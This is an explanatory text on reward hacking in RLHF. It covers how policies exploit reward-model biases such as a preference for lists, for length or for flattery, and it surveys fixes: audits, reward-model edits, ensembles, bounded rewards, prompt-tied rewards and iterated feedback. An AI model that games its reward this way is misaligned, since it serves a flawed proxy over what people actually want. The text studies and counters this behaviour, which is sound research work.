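Before training a policy, developers can estimate how common a feature will become. They sample answers from the reference policy, give each a weight of exp(r/β), and calculate the weighted share that have the feature. For a sample of 1,000 condolence letters, 50 of which contain lists, this gives the same 98% as the exponential formula.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates gains in reward this way, using the same covariance formula as Shapira and colleagues. Fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of β needed more. A feature that appears in one answer in 10,000 will probably be missing from a sample of 1,000. The forecast describes the best policy under the objective. In the paper's experiments, best-of-n came close to that policy, but PPO, GRPO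 and DPO gained much less reward for the same KL divergence, so a real policy may produce fewer lists than forecast.

Counting how often a feature appears in the policy's answers during training shows whether it is becoming more common. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Helping or Herding?* while training a chatbot on Anthropic's public comparisons. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list format, so checking the comparisons would not have revealed the problem. By the end of training, roughly 50% of the policy's answers were in list format.

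Detecting a change in a rare feature takes a very large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a feature's rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers, at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about 23,500 answers from each of the two versions of the policy. Comparing the frequency of every word in those answers can also reveal habits that nobody listed in advance, as Juzek and Ward did with finished models. This comparison works well for "goblin" but poorly for flattery, which has no fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's goblin audit traced the word back to the reward, so someone had to notice the word first.

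The same counts should cover prompts and system prompts that training didn't use, since a habit can spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded. Like the original list, these tests are limited by what somebody chose to include, so an audit of recipes, coding and medical advice can miss list formatting in letters of condolence.

### Correcting a feature by name

Once an audit has identified a feature, developers can retrain the reward model on contrast pairs, give the feature a separate score, or subtract a penalty from the reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026) combines an automatic search with retraining. The search used 50 pairs of answers and identified six suspect preferences, including those for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Retraining improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

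Another method edits the reward model without retraining it. The final layer calculates a score as w · h, where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer and w is a list of weights. Suppose adding a list moves h in a direction c, which has length 1. Replacing w with

w − (w · c)c

means that movement along c no longer changes the score. Developers can estimate c from a modest number of contrast pairs.

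Fein and colleagues report that a similar correction reduced simple biases without making the reward less accurate, but other biases persisted. The edit above also removes the points for lists on every prompt, including requests for recipes, where people want lists. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a more selective version that adjusts which features it corrects, and by how much, for each new dataset. It can correct only features from a predefined set.

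### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble, or group of reward models, doesn't require anyone to name the feature. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

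Suppose the five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5, because one model gave it a 6. Its lowest score is 1, and subtracting half the variance reduces its average to 0, so both cautious methods rank the second answer higher.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained much smaller proxy models on its labels. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. When best-of-n chose from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

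With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The main drawback of an ensemble is having to train five reward models and run all of them on every sampled answer.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with comparisons labelled by people. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two reward models built from different language models scored different answers highest, out of the same 16, more than half the time, so their errors on the best-scoring answers were partly independent.

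An ensemble of reward models with different starting models therefore worked better than one whose members shared a starting model. On Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single larger reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Ensembles of the larger reward models raised this to 87.3% with a shared starting model and 90% with different ones. However, training five language models from scratch is expensive, and it didn't prevent the rise in lists. The policy whose share of lists reached roughly 50% was trained against the average of five reward models with different starting models. Using an ensemble also doubled the length of summaries.

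A judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can share its mistakes. In these results, a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons detected less overoptimisation than PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them.

### Why averaging leaves a shared error

The five models in an ensemble learn from the same comparisons. Changing the seed doesn't add the combinations missing from the troubleshooting data, so each model still has to divide the 1.39 points between correctness and lists. Similar networks will probably divide them in similar ways.

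Suppose the reward models give lists an average bonus of 0.69 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between models. Averaging five of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.09 but leaves the expected bonus at 0.69. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still puts lists in about 98% of condolence letters.

Taking the lowest score helps a little. If the models agree on everything else, the lowest of five bonuses averages 0.46 points, which still produces lists in 84% of letters. The lowest bonus would average zero only with roughly 2,000 models. Subtracting half the variance removes only 0.02 points, because the models largely agree.

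Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the general result for averages. As the number of reward models, n, grows, the expected quality of the resulting policy converges on that of a policy trained on their shared average, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The policy's target is therefore only as accurate as that average, and adding more models that share a bias only reproduces the bias more precisely.

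Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles are good at detecting uncertainty near the boundary between winning and losing answers but are often too confident about answers far from the training data. Policy optimisation moves the policy towards those distant answers, where all the models in an ensemble may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

This also helps explain the difference between the two experiments. Coste and colleagues' label errors were random, and averaging and caution can reduce random errors. Real raters share habits, and their comparisons have gaps that affect every model in the ensemble.

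### Putting a ceiling on the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model alone and change how PPO uses its score. They replace the score r with

σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of an answer to the same prompt from the starting model. The new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that raters would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. It can't exceed 1, so extremely high scores bring almost no extra reward. IPO uses a similar idea for training directly on comparisons.

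Adding a list worth 0.69 points always raises the new reward, but the increase is smaller for answers that already score higher. The reward rises from 0.50 to 0.67 for an answer that scores the same as the reference, but only from 0.953 to 0.976 for an answer already 3 points ahead.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B for one pass over UltraFeedback and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the results with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.

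| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Length relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.4% | 2.2 times |
| Score clipped to a normal range | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Two-part reward, without the length part | 0.0% | 4.1 times |
| Score from a reward model made by averaging five models' weights | 63.2% | 1.2 times |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values | 70.9% | 1.3 times |
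| Bounded reward | 75.4% | 1.3 times |

Over two passes of training, the bounded reward continued to work, while the next two methods deteriorated. The bounded reward needs only one reference answer per prompt, so it adds little overhead. The original score is a weak baseline, however, because its win rate of 0.4% means that training had destroyed the policy. The KL penalty was also very small (β = 0.005). Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced overoptimisation, although the bounded reward still gave a higher win rate.

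Part of the benefit probably comes from the smaller scale of the reward. Near the starting point, the sigmoid shrinks score differences to about a quarter of their size, which is like quadrupling β. At β = 0.1, the reduced gain of 0.167 points for a list would raise the share of lists from 5% to 22%, compared with 98% without the sigmoid. At β = 0.005, nearly all responses would still be lists.

The sigmoid also never changes the order of two scores for the same prompt, so best-of-n chooses the same answer with or without it. A ceiling can stop optimisation from pushing a policy towards extreme scores, but a reward model that scores a letter with a list above a plain one will still do so.

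### Tying the reward to the prompt

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* addresses reward models whose scores depend too little on the prompt. It uses a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer. If the answer responds to the prompt, the reconstruction error should be low.

The decoder learns from 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The answers to a prompt vary in length and style but respond to the same request, so training encourages the decoder to ignore style. In tests, the original answer had a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. The decoder did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it supplies different information from the raters' choices.

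The reward model then trains on the loss

−ln σ[(r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)]

where k controls the strength of the correction. Suppose raters choose an answer 80% of the time and its lower reconstruction error makes the second term −0.5. The best-fitting reward gap is then 1.89 instead of 1.39. If the rejected answer reflects the prompt better by the same amount, the gap shrinks to 0.89.

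The correction raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. In a small test on requests for help, an ordinary reward model preferred the lengthened version of an answer to the shortened one about 75% of the time, while the corrected model chose each almost equally often. The corrected model also preferred an answer that stayed on topic to one that drifted 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0%.

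When the reward model chose the best of eight answers, the win rate adjusted for length rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%. The researchers didn't train a policy with PPO, so we don't know how well the correction would work under stronger optimisation.

The method needs an extra decoder and several answers per prompt, but no new human judgements. Its weakness is that relevance is an imperfect measure of quality. Refusing a harmful request can look off-topic, so the researchers turned the correction off for about 7% of the training pairs, but accuracy on safety still fell slightly. An answer can also be on topic but wrong. And if two condolence letters say the same thing, one as a list and one in prose, their reconstruction errors should be similar, so the correction does little to reduce the reward model's bias towards the list.

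### Collecting new comparisons from the latest policy

A policy's answers change during training, so the original comparisons become less useful for judging them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests collecting new comparisons over four rounds. In each round, the current policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model and used it to train the policy again with PPO.

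They compared training the reward model on only the latest round of comparisons, on all the comparisons collected so far, and on a sample from all rounds that was the same size as one round. Using all the comparisons worked best, but much of the advantage probably came from having up to four times as much data, since the equal-sized sample was only slightly better than the latest round alone.

Restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version in each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a point between the original and latest policies produced steady improvement but did not match the results of restarting. Averaging reward models from different rounds helped little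 with the smaller reward models and more with larger ones.

After the first round, heavy optimisation drove the gold score below zero. With later reward models the score stayed positive, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained. Each round needs new verdicts and a full training run, and keeping all the old data makes each reward model slower to train than the last.

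The gold model also defined quality, so the simulated rater's preferences could not be wrong. Human raters who like lists will choose them again in new rounds of feedback. If every prompt is still about routers, those rounds also can't show that lists are wrong for condolences.

Even with suitable raters and prompts, the latest policy may supply few useful comparisons. If 98% of its condolence letters have lists, only about 39 of 1,000 pairs will contain one letter with a list and one without. The original policy, with lists in 5% of letters, would supply about 95 such pairs, which is one reason to keep the old data. Pairing a letter from each policy would supply about 930. But the newer letters will differ in other ways too, so raters might choose the one with a list because it is better written. Developers still need some contrast pairs to tell whether raters are choosing the list or the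 better writing.

### Choosing a correction

The table compares these corrections by the faults described at the start.

| Correction | Finite-sample error | Missing coverage | Shared taste | Excessive optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Reduces it | Helps only where the models disagree | No effect | Reduces it in part |
| Bounded reward | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Reduces it |
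| Reward tied to the prompt | Little effect | Helps if the reward ignores the prompt | Helps with some tastes unrelated to the prompt | Untested with PPO |
| New comparisons, same raters | Reduces it | Helps if prompts and answers vary | No effect | Reduces it |
| Contrast pairs for a named feature | Reduces it for that feature | Reduces it for that feature | Helps only with different raters | No direct effect |

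A few simple tests can help developers tell the faults apart. Suppose a reward model adds 0.69 points for lists in condolence letters. If models trained on separate samples of comparisons give very different values, chance is the likely cause. If the values are similar, the developers can show contrast pairs to the original raters. An even split in the raters' choices points to missing coverage, because the raters have no preference for lists in such letters. If they choose lists two times in three, but people from outside the pool don't, the preference is particular to that pool. If none of these tests finds a fault but quality still falls as β decreases, the policy is probably being optimised too far.

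A taste that raters share is the hardest of these to correct, because someone has to overrule them. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. They reported that relabelling the harmful examples produced a 37% gain in safety on RewardBench 2 with no loss of general performance. Few people would object to overruling votes for toxic answers, but overruling votes for lists is harder to justify, since many users want lists.
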